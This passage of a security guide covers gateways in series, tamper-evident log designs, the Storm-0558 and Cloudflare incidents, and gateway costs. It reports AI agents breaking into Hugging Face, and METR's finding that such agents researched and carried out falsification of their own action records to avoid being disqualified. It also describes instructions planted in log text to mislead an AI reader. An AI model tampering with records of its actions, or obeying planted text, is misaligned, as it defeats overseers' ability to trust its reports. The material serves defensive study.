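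The gateways also have to be in series, so that every message passes through both. If each guards its own route to the same component, an attacker needs to get past only one. If each gateway independently misses 5% of attacks, an attack tried on both routes has an almost 10% chance of getting through, compared with 5% for a single gateway.

Mogull (2026) recommends barriers in series in a paper for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. For industrial control systems and other critical networks, he first advises cutting every route to the internet. If that is impossible, he suggests a one-way link such as a data diode or, failing that, at least two inline firewalls from different vendors, so that an attacker needs more than one zero-day. Cisco sponsored the paper and sells firewalls, so advice to buy more of them suits its business, although buying from different vendors would send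 some of the money to a competitor.

Products from different vendors can share the same flaws. A company that had put a Check Point gateway behind a Palo Alto firewall would have followed the advice and still had the PHP2Shell flaws in both. The second product might have caused the attackers some extra work, since they needed another flaw to gain full control of a Check Point gateway, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploited in Destructive Check Point Gateway Attacks* (2026). Before buying a second gateway, the shop should compare the two products' components as well as their vendors. Two gateways also fail together if one stolen administrator password opens both.

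An attacker that adapts to refusals can weaken the protection of two independent gateways. If each variant of an attack has a 5% chance of passing each gateway, an attacker needs about 400 tries, on average, to find one that passes both. But if the attacker can tell which gateway refused a message, and can change the part that caused the refusal without affecting the other gateway's decision, it can defeat them one at a time, in about 20 tries each. Both gateways should therefore give the same short refusal, and the inner one should raise an alert whenever it refuses a message, because that message has already passed the outer one.

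### Rules that the gateway cannot change

A common precaution is to make a gateway's rules read-only, so that only a separate management system can change them. This prevents accidental changes and stops an intruder with limited access from adding an exception, but an intruder with full control of the gateway can run different code that ignores the rules.

Only something outside a captured gateway can restrain it. The shop's package mirror, for example, needs to contact a few public package sources. A separate firewall could allow those connections and refuse all others. It could also accept changes to its rules only from the management network. Mogull wants management pages to reject all traffic from untrusted networks and require a second proof of identity. In a stricter design, another machine would fetch approved packages and deliver them to the mirror. The mirror would then need no internet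 access, and an intruder who captured it would still have to get past the firewall.

The gateway should not be able to read the credentials for the firewall and the monitoring tools. Otherwise an intruder who captures the gateway could use them to take over both.

These boundaries can also weaken without an attack. OpenAI warns that several unrelated changes made over days or weeks can together open an unintended gap. The Australian manual's minimum of one test every six months could leave such a gap open for months, while an AI attacker may find it within hours. OpenAI is therefore developing tools that use its own models to attack its boundaries regularly.

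## What are the logs good for, and how are they protected?

If an intruder in the order service reads forty thousand addresses in one night, a monitor that reads the database gateway's log can raise an alert during the theft. Weeks later, investigators can use the same log entries to work out whose addresses the intruder took and when the theft began. If they suspect an employee, the log may help to prove who sent the requests. Employees who know about the log may also decide not to attempt a theft.

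Each use of the log has different requirements. Alerts are useful only if entries arrive within seconds and staff act on the alerts, which OpenAI's staff did not do in June 2026. To reconstruct an intrusion, investigators need entries from before the break-in, which may have happened more than a year earlier. Proof requires entries that identify one sender and that nobody, including the shop's administrators, could have changed unnoticed. Deterrence works only on people who believe that someone will read the log and that they can't edit it themselves.

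AI agents may respond to a log by attacking it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examines the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Each agent had to break into a test program and retrieve a secret called a flag. The agents soon found a way to calculate the flags without breaking in, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them. They therefore considered the calculated flags unusable and extensively researched how to falsify or delete their own records. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check.

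### What to record for one order

When the shop charges £60 for the two kettles, the payment gateway might write this entry:

```
time        2026-12-05 14:03:07.412 UTC
sender      order service, copy 3 (signature valid)
action      charge
arguments   order ORD-00048213, customer 70551, 6000 pence, GBP
message     hash of the bytes received
decision    allowed
rules       payment gateway rules, version 118
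trace       7f3a20c1
```

The sender is the identity the gateway verified, not a name given in the message. The first gateway assigns the trace number when the order arrives, and each component copies it into its messages, so an investigator can find the same order in all five logs. The version number shows which rules applied at the time; the limit on charges, for example, may have been different in the spring. If the gateway refuses a message, the entry should also give the reason.

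A command's arguments can completely change the meaning of a log entry. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the July 2026 break-in, told Fortune (2026) that every destructive command the agent sent to the cloud provider included the setting "DryRun=True", which makes the system simulate the command without carrying it out. In a log that recorded only the actions, it would have looked as if the agent had really carried out those commands.

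A hash function turns any data into a short value of fixed length, and with a good one nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same value. The recorded hash is useful when the gateway has misread a message. For the charge with two amounts, the log shows an ordinary £60. But if the order service is supposed to send every charge in one standard form, an investigator can rebuild the message from the recorded arguments and hash it. The result won't match the recorded hash, which shows that the gateway received a different message.

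The log should not contain passwords, secret keys, login tokens or full card numbers, because many people and programs read logs, and a thief who copied the log would get every secret in it. For a login, the gateway can record the customer number and whether the password was right. Even this can capture a password, because people sometimes type theirs into the username box.

Hashing a card number doesn't hide it well. The first six digits of a 16-digit number identify the bank and the last four often appear on receipts, so a thief who has both needs to try at most a million combinations, which takes a computer about a second. The shop can instead use HMAC with a key stored away from the log. Investigators with the key can still tell whether two entries concern the same card, but a thief without it can't test guesses. The same method works for delivery addresses that the shop needs to match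 but not read.

### Linking the entries in a chain

An intruder who can edit the log may try to remove the evidence. A hash chain makes such changes detectable by including the previous entry's hash in the calculation of the next one:

```
h(i) = H( h(i−1), m(i) )

m(i)   contents of entry i
h(i)   hash stored with entry i
H      a public hash function
h(0)   a fixed starting value
```

Suppose the payment gateway's log has three entries. The hashes here are invented and shortened to four characters, while real ones often have 64.

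| Entry | Contents | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Charge £60, order 48213, allowed | 5c1e |
| 2 | Refund £60, order 48213, allowed | a907 |
| 3 | Charge £25, order 48214, allowed | 3fd2 |

To hide the false refund, the intruder changes "allowed" to "refused" in entry 2. When the shop checks the log, it hashes 5c1e together with the altered entry and gets e46b instead of a907, so it knows that something has changed. The intruder can make entry 2 pass this check by storing e46b as its new hash. The shop then detects the change at entry 3, because hashing e46b together with the contents of entry 3 gives 71c8 instead of 3fd2.

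But the intruder can replace that hash too. The hash function is public, so a program can recalculate a chain of a million entries in seconds, producing a consistent log in which the gateway refused the refund. The only remaining sign is that the last hash, called the head of the chain, has changed from 3fd2 to 71c8. The shop can detect this if it has stored 3fd2 on a machine that the intruder doesn't control, but the intruder will change a copy kept beside the log. A safely stored head also reveals whether an intruder has deleted entry 3, which the log alone wouldn't show because the first two entries still form a valid chain.

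The shop also has to decide how often to send the head elsewhere. With a million entries a day, sending it once a minute leaves up to about 700 recent entries that an intruder could rewrite unnoticed. Sending the entries themselves is better, because a hash can show that an entry has changed but can't restore the original. The receiving machine should accept new entries from the gateway but refuse its requests to change or delete old ones. Kutscher recommends this kind of central, long-term storage for network devices in particular, because they have little storage of their own and often leave investigators few traces.

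### Keys that change with every entry

A gateway may lose contact with the machine that stores its log. In 1998 Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey designed a method that still protects the entries written before an intruder arrived. The gateway and a trusted machine start with the same secret key. For each entry, the gateway uses the current key to compute a code over the chain's latest hash. It then hashes the key to make the next one and erases the old key:

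```
code(i) = HMAC( k(i), h(i) )
k(i+1)  = H( k(i) ),   then erase k(i)
```

An intruder who takes over the gateway just before entry 1,000 finds the key k(1000) and can calculate every later key from it. But to alter entry 2 without detection, the intruder would need k(2), and nobody can reverse the hash function to get it. The trusted machine kept the first key, so it can calculate all the others and check every code. Cryptographers call such keys forward-secure. Schneier and Kelsey also encrypted each entry with a key derived from the changing secret, which stops the intruder from reading old entries.

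The intruder can still delete the whole log or write false entries from number 1,000 onwards. If the intruder removes entries 991 to 999, nobody without k(991) can write a valid replacement, so the valid part of the log ends at 990. The trusted machine will detect the missing entries if it checks for regular entries from the gateway while the gateway is still handling orders. The method also depends on the gateway erasing its old keys, and a forgotten backup of its memory could contain one.

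### Logs arranged as a tree

Checking an old entry against the head of a chain means recalculating every hash that follows it. In 2009 Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach described a log that avoids this by arranging the hashes as a tree. With four entries, whose hashes are a, b, c and d, the tree looks like this:

```
             root = H(p, q)
            /              \
     p = H(a, b)        q = H(c, d)
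      /      \           /      \
     a        b         c        d
```

To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the shop supplies the entry, a and q. The checker hashes the entry to get b, combines a and b to get p, combines p and q to get the root, and compares this with the root stored elsewhere. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of a million entries has about 20 hashes. For a log of 80 million entries, Crosby and Wallach's prototype produced a 3 KB proof, while a hash chain might have needed 800 MB.

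The shop could therefore prove to the card company that one charge was in the log without revealing any other customer's orders. A similar short proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged. The shop could cheat by keeping two versions of the log and showing each to a different checker, so the checkers have to compare the roots they received. The public logs of website certificates, which help browsers detect certificates issued by mistake, use the same kind of tree.

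### What an intact log leaves unproved

None of these methods proves that an entry was true when the gateway wrote it. The entry that shows £60 when the customer paid £6,000 would pass every check, as would entries from a captured gateway that allowed a refund but recorded a refusal. In METR's investigation, about 7% of the agent records it evaluated were falsified in places, although only on a small scale. The agents had found a way to make a record show a different command from the one they ran, and a hash chain would have preserved the false version.

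An intact log can still be incomplete. A message that bypasses the gateway leaves no entry, and METR's data lacked a small part of the agents' activity. The best check is a second record made by a separate system. The shop can compare the payment gateway's log with the payment service's log and the card company's statement. To hide a refund, an intruder then has to falsify all three, and most intruders in the shop's systems can't reach the card company's record.

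A log also doesn't always prove who sent a message. A gateway that can check HMAC codes can also forge them, so the log can settle a dispute between the gateway and the order service only if it keeps messages with their digital signatures. Even a valid signature doesn't prove who sent the message, because someone may have stolen the signing key.

### The log that exposed Storm-0558

A group with links to the Chinese state, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, used a stolen key to get into mailboxes at 22 organisations, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

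The group had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign login tokens, which services accept as proof that a user has logged in. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw made Microsoft's business email service accept it too. The email service therefore treated the intruders as legitimate users.

The State Department detected the intruders because it kept a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records access to mailboxes. Its staff had studied which applications normally opened mail and had written a rule, called "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag any departure from that pattern. The rule had raised false alarms before, and this activity could also have been normal, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft on 16 June 2023. CISA later simulated the theft and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided creating these log entries.

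The log came only with a more expensive licence, which few if any of the other victims had. Microsoft switched it on for them after the discovery but couldn't give them earlier entries, because it had never collected them. The Commerce Department first learned from Microsoft that intruders had taken its data on 21 June, and later records showed access as early as 6 June. The licence alone would not have been enough, since the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations examined this very large log in detail.

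Microsoft's own logs also had gaps. The company investigated 46 theories about the theft of the key, and nine months later it still didn't know how or when the key was stolen. Because it normally kept some logs for only 30 days, the intrusion may also have begun earlier than the published date of 15 May. The clearest evidence came after Microsoft cancelled the key, because no legitimate system used it from then on and any attempt to sign with it had to come from the intruders.

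The Board recommended that cloud companies log all access to customers' business data, provide the log at no extra charge and keep it for at least six months. For systems that hold signing keys, it wanted logs to cover the whole time a key is in use and at least two more years. Under that rule, Microsoft would have had records going back to 2016.

In July 2023 Microsoft announced that its standard plan would include detailed records of email access, and that it would keep standard logs for 180 days instead of 90. In February 2024 it began providing the expanded logs to all US federal agencies that use its audit service. These changes remove the extra charge that had left most victims without evidence, but customers still have to write rules like Big Yellow Taxi and investigate the results.

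Intruders who used BRICKSTORM stayed on network devices for nearly 400 days, so even 180 days of logs would not be enough. Kutscher warns that companies that keep logs for 90 days can't find out how such intruders got in. The shop should keep at least the entries from its narrow internal links for well over a year, despite the cost of storage.

### Reconstructing 17,600 actions at Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face investigated an intruder that had left far more evidence than a person would. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model separates real threats from noise in the company's security signals every day, and that a combination of these signals revealed the break-in. According to SANS, each early probe had been too minor to report on its own.

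Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or nearly three a minute. Most failed, but failed attempts are also evidence, and the company told Fortune that AI agents increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret".

The reconstruction relied heavily on the intruder's own logs. The agents had taken over a program on another company's cloud service and used it as a base for the attack. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the logs from this base and matched them with its own records from the machines that process datasets, from its API and from an affected container. The agents had encrypted many of their instructions, but open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, helped to decipher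 most of them.

Other defenders can't count on finding such a record. The agents had full control of the base and might have erased the logs or filled them with false entries. Hugging Face's own records were an independent check, because a command in the recovered log should have left a trace on the machine that ran it. Other defenders can plan to keep similar records of their own systems.

Hugging Face used AI agents to read the combined log, build the timeline, list the credentials that the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days. It first tried leading models that AI companies run on their own servers, but its requests contained large numbers of real attack commands. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a company investigating an attack from someone planning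 one.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs inside the company. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model tested and ready before an incident, but doesn't regard the episode as an argument against safeguards. Rob T. Lee gives the same advice in his article for SANS and in a post-mortem he co-wrote. In the article, he also warns against relying on a provider to grant an exception during an emergency.

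AI readers can make mistakes that are hard to notice in such a large log. METR also had to leave much of its analysis to AI agents, which it called "often-unreliable". An investigator should therefore have the model cite the entry number for each claim, and check the important claims by hand. Reading the log won't settle every question. Lee reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because its staff couldn't tell leftover test code from software that hides an intruder.

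### Intruders' hours and defenders' days

Recent figures suggest that many intruders finish long before anyone notices them. The table combines Kutscher's figures for 2025 with those of the security company CrowdStrike (2026) and IBM's annual survey, as reported in SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. It also includes a ransomware attack in which a person left most of the work to AI agents, as described in Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*. The attack's duration comes from eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours*.

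| What happened | Time taken | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One criminal group passed its access to another | 22 seconds (median) | Kutscher |
| Criminals spread beyond the first machine | 29 minutes (average), 27 seconds (fastest) | CrowdStrike |
| AI agents broke into a company network | Under 10 hours | eSecurity Planet |
| OpenAI's agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator control in several clusters | Under 13 hours | OpenAI |
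| Victims learned of an intrusion | 14 days (median) | Kutscher |
| Victims learned of spying or of North Korean IT workers on their staff | 122 days (median) | Kutscher |
| Companies identified a breach, then contained it | 183 days, then 64 more (mean) | SecureWorld |

The 14-day and 183-day figures conflict less than they seem to, because a few intrusions that last for years can raise a mean a great deal but hardly affect a median, and the two sources cover different companies. By either measure, an AI intruder that needs ten hours would usually finish before the victim noticed. Unit 42 estimates that human teams would normally have needed about two weeks for the same work, which would have given the victim a reasonable chance of catching them partway through.

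For many victims, then, the log will be more useful for finding out what happened than for stopping it. Faster detection is possible, though. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of Kutscher's cases, up from 43% a year earlier. Hugging Face discovered its intruder within days, but the agents had already spent a weekend moving between its clusters. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. The fastest criminals need only seconds, so stopping them depends on the gateway's automatic containment.

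### Hostile text in the log

Outsiders write much of the text in a log. The shop's first gateway may record customers' names, search terms and the browser description sent with each request. It may record these even for requests it refuses, so an attacker can put text in the log without getting past the filter.

Such text caused trouble long before AI models read logs. If a log has one entry per line, the part of a name after a line break can look like a separate entry. The gateway can prevent this by writing line breaks as a visible code. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a worse problem, Log4Shell, in a logging library that many Java programs used. The library treated certain text in the messages it recorded as instructions, which let an attacker run code on the machine keeping the log.

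Planted instructions can fool an AI model that reads the log, just as they can fool one that inspects messages. For example, an attacker could set the browser description to a sentence claiming that the next thousand requests belong to an approved security test and need not be reported. A hash chain doesn't help, because it protects the attacker's sentence along with the rest of the log. CrowdStrike found that attackers had put malicious prompts into generative AI tools at more than 90 organisations, though that figure isn't specific to tools that read logs.

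The shop can limit the damage by storing text from senders separately from the facts the gateway established itself, such as the time, the verified sender and the decision. Ordinary code can count address reads from those facts alone, so it will raise an alert at forty thousand regardless of what senders write. The model can then explain alerts and add new ones, but it should not be able to close an alert, delete an entry or change a rule. It should also run without internet access, so that a deceived model can't send the log to anyone.

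Hiding all outside text from the model would be safer, but it would also hide many attacks. One way into Hugging Face was text in a dataset's configuration, and a model that never saw such text would have had little chance of explaining how the intruder got in.

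## What does a gateway cost in speed, upkeep and outages?

The shop's gateways slow down every order because they stop each message to inspect it. The shop also pays people to keep the rules up to date, and it loses sales when a gateway breaks and blocks traffic.

### Delay and computing power

When a sidecar proxy parses each message, parsing causes most of the delay. *Dissecting Overheads of Service Mesh Sidecars* (Zhu, She and colleagues, 2023) measured Envoy, the proxy that Istio and many other service meshes use. On two test applications, Envoy made requests take 27% to 269% longer and raised processor use by 42% to 163%, depending on its settings. Parsing made up 63% to 77% of the overhead when Envoy parsed each web request. If Envoy only passed the bytes along, most of the overhead came from moving data between programs.

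Newer tests gave similar results. *Enforcing Application-Layer Policies in eBPF* (Brandner, Panda and colleagues, 2026) used a small imitation of a social network, where the average request took 7.2 milliseconds, 3.4 of them due to Envoy. Parsing took 1.8 milliseconds, even though Envoy's only rule was to route requests by their web address. *Meshlib* (Mostafaei and Van Liempd, 2026) tested Cilium, a mesh that makes simple checks inside the operating system and uses Envoy only for rules that depend on a message's contents. Turning on such rules roughly tripled both delay and processor use. The shop can therefore check who is calling with fairly little delay and processor time, but checking what the caller is asking for takes more of both.

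Measurements of the delay added by whole meshes vary widely. *MANATEE* (2026) tested software that controls mobile phone networks, with sidecars that forwarded messages without parsing them. The sidecars increased the delay by 60% to 75%, but the increase was well under a millisecond. Linkerd (2025), which makes a rival to Istio, found that Istio's sidecars added 19.9 milliseconds to the 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of requests finish. With Linkerd's own sidecars, that time was nearly 3 milliseconds shorter than with no mesh. Since sidecars add work to every request, differences of a few milliseconds in that benchmark are probably noise.

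Bremler Barr, Lavi and colleagues (2024, *Technical Report*) found in a test that much heavier traffic caused much longer delays. They also tested Istio's ambient mode, which replaces the sidecars with one small proxy on each machine.

| Test | Gateway | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|
| Brandner and colleagues | Envoy, parsing web requests | 3.4 ms (average) |
| *MANATEE* | Istio sidecars, forwarding only | 60–75%, under 1 ms |
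| Linkerd | Istio sidecars, 200 requests a second | 19.9 ms (99th percentile) |
| Bremler Barr and colleagues | Istio sidecars, 3,200 requests a second | 380 ms (99th percentile) |
| Bremler Barr and colleagues | Istio ambient mode, same load | 20 ms (99th percentile) |

The shop averages only 12 requests a second, so the lower figures are a better guide for it.

A gateway would also use little computing power. Istio's *Performance and Scalability* reports that a sidecar handling 1,000 requests a second uses a fifth of a virtual processor and 60 MB of memory. Memory use depends on how much configuration the sidecar holds, so a quiet sidecar may need nearly as much as a busy one. A company running 1,000 copies of its services would need about 60 GB of memory for the sidecars. In ambient mode, the proxy on each machine needs only 12 MB, but it can't read the messages. To read them, the operator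 has to add a larger proxy, which uses slightly more processing power than a sidecar.

### When 16 milliseconds matter

If the order service sends four separate requests to the database, an order crosses a gateway eight times. At 2 milliseconds per crossing, that adds 16 milliseconds. On an order page that normally takes 400 milliseconds to load, the customer waits 4% longer and won't notice. But the same delay would make a price service that normally answers in 3 milliseconds take more than six times as long.

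The shop can often save more time by sending fewer requests through the gateway than by buying a faster one. If the order service looks up 500 addresses one after another for the morning's labels, the gateway adds a second in total. One request for all 500 adds about 2 milliseconds, but the gateway then has to count addresses instead of requests towards the hourly limit. Otherwise, an intruder could get around the limit by requesting many addresses at once.

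Averages also hide occasional long waits. Suppose 99 in 100 messages cross the gateway in 2 milliseconds, but the other takes 50 milliseconds because the gateway is busy. If each order needs eight crossings and the slow ones are independent, 7.7% of orders will have at least one slow crossing.

### Cheaper checks

A gateway can work faster by reading less of each message. Beeline, a system built by Brandner and colleagues, generates a small program for a given set of rules and runs it in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The program extracts only the headers that the rules need. This cut the gateway's delay from 3.4 milliseconds to 0.12. The researchers examined rules from 2,417 open-source projects and judged that 89% could run this way, while an ordinary proxy would handle the rest. However, the kernel accepts only programs simple enough for it to check every path through them.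 Beeline's speed also depends on skipping most of the message, so it may not speed up checks like the shop's £2,000 limit, which applies to an amount in the body.

Once a gateway has the information it needs, applying another rule takes little time. *eMicro* (2026) reports one microsecond to check each rule about the chain of services behind a request. *SafeTree* (2025) measured 0.082 milliseconds per service for checks on such chains, or about 0.7 milliseconds over eight crossings. *SafeNom* (2026) describes rules that also compare data, such as requiring the customer number in a database query to match the one the front end received. Such a rule could catch an order service that looks up someone other than the customer who asked. But SafeNom's monitors store their records in message headers and rely on the services to pass them on, so an intruder inside a service might be able to alter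 the records.

Meshlib saves time by moving the check inside the receiving service, which has to parse the request anyway. In the Meshlib paper's tests, it was faster than Istio, Linkerd and ordinary Cilium. The check and the service use the same parsed request, so they also can't read it as calling different functions.

Mostafaei and Van Liempd acknowledge that a captured service could bypass a check in its own process. As with sidecars, the check at the payment service's end would still work against an intruder in the order service. But a hostile message would reach the payment service's parser before being inspected, and if the intruder then took over the payment service, they could falsify its record of the message. The shop would do better to accept the delay on that link and keep a separate gateway.

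### Messages too long to read

Gateways also save time and memory by reading only the beginning of a long message. When Amazon's web application firewall protects a load balancer, it inspects at most the first 8 KB of a request's body, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud division. The default limit for several other services is 16 KB, which customers can raise to 64 KB for an extra charge, according to AWS's *RequestBodyAssociatedResourceTypeConfig*. If the firewall allows a request, the application receives all of it, including the part that the firewall didn't inspect.

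Each rule has a setting for requests that exceed the limit. Customers who use the AWS website have to choose this setting, but for everyone else the default is to inspect the request up to the limit and ignore the rest. An attack that starts after the limit then gets through, even though Amazon's firewall withstood every parsing trick that Akhavani and colleagues tried.

The firewall also receives only the first 200 headers of a request, so a rule that inspects all headers misses any beyond that. AWS warns that the firewall does not apply its body rules to requests that use gRPC, a common format for messages between services.

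The shop can close most of this gap at no cost. Its orders are under 1 KB, so it can block any order over 8 KB. Photographs of damaged kettles are larger, and AWS advises writing a narrow rule that admits only the long requests a site needs. The shop could accept photographs at a single web address and send them to a separate program that checks and resizes them.

A gateway that inspects more of each message has to hold more of it in memory. With 10,000 requests in progress, a limit of 128 KB per request takes up to 1.28 GB, and a limit of 1 MB takes up to 10 GB. Cloudflare was raising its limit from 128 KB to 1 MB in December 2025 when part of its network failed.

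### Reading encrypted messages

To inspect an encrypted message, a gateway has to decrypt it or get the keys from one of the two ends. Otherwise it can check only what encryption leaves visible, mainly the message's sender, destination, size and timing.

The shop can easily decrypt traffic between its own components because it controls both ends and issues their certificates. Bremler Barr and colleagues found that, without a mesh, encryption in which both sides prove their identity added at most 3% to the delay, although it could double processor and memory use. Istio's sidecars, which also parsed the messages and collected statistics, added 166% to the delay.

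Traffic leaving the shop is harder to inspect. To read what the payment service sends to the card company, the egress gateway has to impersonate the card company, using a certificate that the shop has configured its own machines to trust. The payment service then can't check the card company's real certificate itself and has to rely on the gateway to check it properly.

In 2017 Zakir Durumeric and colleagues looked for signs of interception in connections to Firefox's update servers, a group of shopping sites and Cloudflare. They found that between 4% and 11% of connections had been intercepted. Interception had weakened the security of 97% of the intercepted connections to Firefox, 32% of those to the shopping sites and 54% of those to Cloudflare. Some of the intercepting products offered encryption methods that attackers already knew how to break. Products have changed since then, so the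 percentages are out of date, but an intercepted connection still has two halves and is only as secure as the weaker one.

In its manual, the Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to decrypt and inspect encrypted web traffic at their gateways. The US National Security Agency recommended in 2019 that organisations do this only once within their networks, because each decrypting device is another place where an intruder can read all the traffic it decrypts.

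A passive sensor can read encrypted traffic if it has the keys. With older encryption, the server's long-lived private key was often enough. TLS 1.3, the current version of the web's standard encryption, uses fresh keys for every connection, so the client or server has to keep sending them to the sensor. Anyone who steals the stored keys and a recording of the traffic can read it.

Message sizes and times can reveal 8 MB of addresses leaving for an unfamiliar destination, but not whether a charge was for £60 or £6,000. The shop can still leave the payment service's outgoing link encrypted, because the gateway in front of the service has already checked the amounts. The service sends small, regular messages to a single company, so the shop can fix the link's destination and cap its volume.

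### Failing open and failing closed

When a gateway breaks, it can fail open and let all traffic through, or fail closed and block it all. Two outages in late 2025 tested both kinds of failure at Cloudflare, whose network stands in front of millions of websites.

On 18 November a change to database permissions caused a query to return duplicate rows. Cloudflare used the query's output to build a file listing the features of a request that its bot detector should examine. The duplicates pushed the file past 200 features, the most the software had reserved memory for (Cloudflare, 2025). The software crashed on the company's newer proxy, and visitors to customers' sites got an error page. Cloudflare says the majority of its core traffic stopped flowing, but gives no percentage. The failures began at 11:20 UTC. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and everything was working by 17:06.

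The older proxy let traffic through but couldn't compute bot scores, so it gave every request a zero. Cloudflare's scores normally run from 1 (certainly automated) to 99 (certainly human), so customers whose rules blocked everything below a threshold blocked many real visitors. For these customers, failing open had nearly the same effect as failing closed. A rule that blocks low scores should treat zero separately, because it means the request has no score.

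Cloudflare at first suspected an attack. The system rebuilt the file every five minutes, and only some of the early versions were faulty, so the network kept recovering and failing again.

The second outage came on 5 December, while Cloudflare was raising its inspection limit to protect customers from the React2Shell flaw. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the new size, so engineers switched it off. They were introducing the higher limit gradually, but the system they used to switch off the tool reached every server within seconds. On the older proxy, this triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of its web traffic. It hit only customers who used both the older proxy and Cloudflare's managed firewall rules.

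The shop faces the same risk on a smaller scale. Suppose each of its five gateways works 99.9% of the time, fails closed, and fails independently of the others. All five will be working only 99.5% of the time, which leaves about 44 hours a year when the shop can't complete an order. A spare copy of each gateway would cut this to under three minutes a year if the copies also failed independently, but they often fail together. In both Cloudflare outages, spare servers didn't help because they had received the same faulty change.

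Cloudflare has since begun releasing most internal configuration changes to a small part of its network first, and the system reverses them automatically if errors rise. If the software can't read a new file, it now continues with the last one that worked, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If it has no usable old file, it fails open or closed depending on the product. The bot detector would now fail open.

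Old rules are usually better than none, but they can be dangerous if the newest change was meant to cut off a component that an attacker has taken over. The shop could let the gateway use most rules for up to a day without an update, but have it refuse requests to the payment service if it hasn't received an update to the list of cancelled keys for ten minutes.

Failing open also gives an attacker a reason to break the gateway. An intruder could overload it on purpose, much as OpenAI's agents overloaded their package proxy. If the gateway fails closed, an attacker can still break it to halt operations, but doesn't gain access by doing so.

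People sometimes make a gateway fail open by hand. During the November outage, some companies may have routed their traffic around Cloudflare to get their sites back online, which also removed its protection. Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for companies to ask afterwards, including who had approved the emergency routing changes and whether anyone planned to undo them.

### Keeping the rules up to date

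Mostafaei and Van Liempd's test application, a simulated railway booking system, needed 126 rules for 37 services, or 3.4 per service. If each service changed what it sends or accepts four times a year, someone would have to review about 150 changes a year, or three a week. The researchers wrote their rules from the connections they observed between the services. This is quick, but it leaves out anything the application does rarely, such as closing the accounts at year-end.

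If the specification isn't updated when the software changes, the gateway blocks legitimate messages that use the new format. For example, if the order service starts sending a "gift note" field that the specification doesn't list, every order with a gift note will fail. The shop can avoid this by first changing the gateway to accept orders with or without the field, then releasing the new order service. It can also generate the specification and the service's message code from the same file, and run a test that stops any release whose messages the gateway would block.

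Specifications that permit too much are harder to notice, because nobody complains. If the shop stops selling gift notes, the gateway may keep accepting them for years. The log can show which rules have matched nothing for 13 months, which is long enough to include annual jobs.

Even a low rate of false blocks can be expensive. If the shop takes 2,000 orders a day, averaging £60 each, and its gateways wrongly refuse 0.1% of them, it loses two orders a day, or almost £44,000 a year, unless the customers try again. AWS re:Post, Amazon's support site, recommends testing new firewall rules away from live traffic in "Count" mode, which records matches without blocking anything. The shop could then run a new rule in the same mode on real orders for a week, to find valid orders it would block, such as the hotel's order for 30 kettles when the limit is 20.

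A week is too long if attackers are already exploiting a flaw, as they were during the React2Shell emergency. Cloudflare similarly sent its bot file to every machine within minutes because attackers change their methods quickly. The shop needs a faster procedure for emergencies, but it can still try a rule on 1% of its traffic for five minutes first. Such a trial would probably have exposed the fault that caused the December outage, since every affected request returned an error.

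### Storage and privacy

If the shop's million daily requests each leave five log entries of 500 bytes, the logs grow by 2.5 GB a day. Keeping 400 days of logs takes 1 TB, which would cost about £20 a month at 2p per gigabyte. If the shop stored whole messages averaging 20 KB instead, it would need 40 TB and pay £800 a month. Services that make logs quickly searchable usually charge far more, so the shop might keep only the latest month searchable and the rest in cheaper storage.

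Privacy is a stronger reason to record less. The logs show what each customer bought, when and from where, and a thief could use them as a second copy of the customer database. UK data protection law bars the shop from keeping personal data longer than it needs to. An investigator may need last year's refund requests, but probably not last year's search terms, so the shop could delete search terms after 30 days.

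Deleting an old entry from a hash-chained log looks the same as tampering. The shop can instead encrypt the personal details in each entry, using a separate key for each customer, and calculate the chain from the encrypted text. To erase a customer's details, it destroys that customer's key. This makes the details unreadable, and the chain still passes its checks.

### Where the shop should put its gateways

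The shop should spend the most on links where a bad message can do serious harm and valid messages are easy to describe. Suppose it also has a search service that holds only the public catalogue, and a store of product pictures.

| Link | Protection | If the gateway breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Browser to front end | WAF, with a size limit, and a monitor | Use the last good rules, then fail open |
| Front end to order service | Strict filter | Fail closed |
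| Order service to database | Strict filter, hourly limits and a monitor | Fail closed |
| Order service to payment service | Strict filter and a sensitive monitor | Fail closed |
| Payment service to card company | Fixed destination and volume cap, no decryption | Fail closed |
| Front end to search service | Passive monitor only | Searches continue |
| Front end to picture store | No inspection | Not applicable |

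The WAF can fail open because the stricter filters behind it still protect the money and the addresses. The shop should make it fail closed whenever the front end has a serious unpatched flaw, because the WAF may then be the only thing keeping attackers out.

If the payment gateway fails closed, the order service can still accept orders, tell customers that payment is pending, and send the charges when the gateway is working again. A few cards will then be refused, so the warehouse should hold each order until its charge succeeds.

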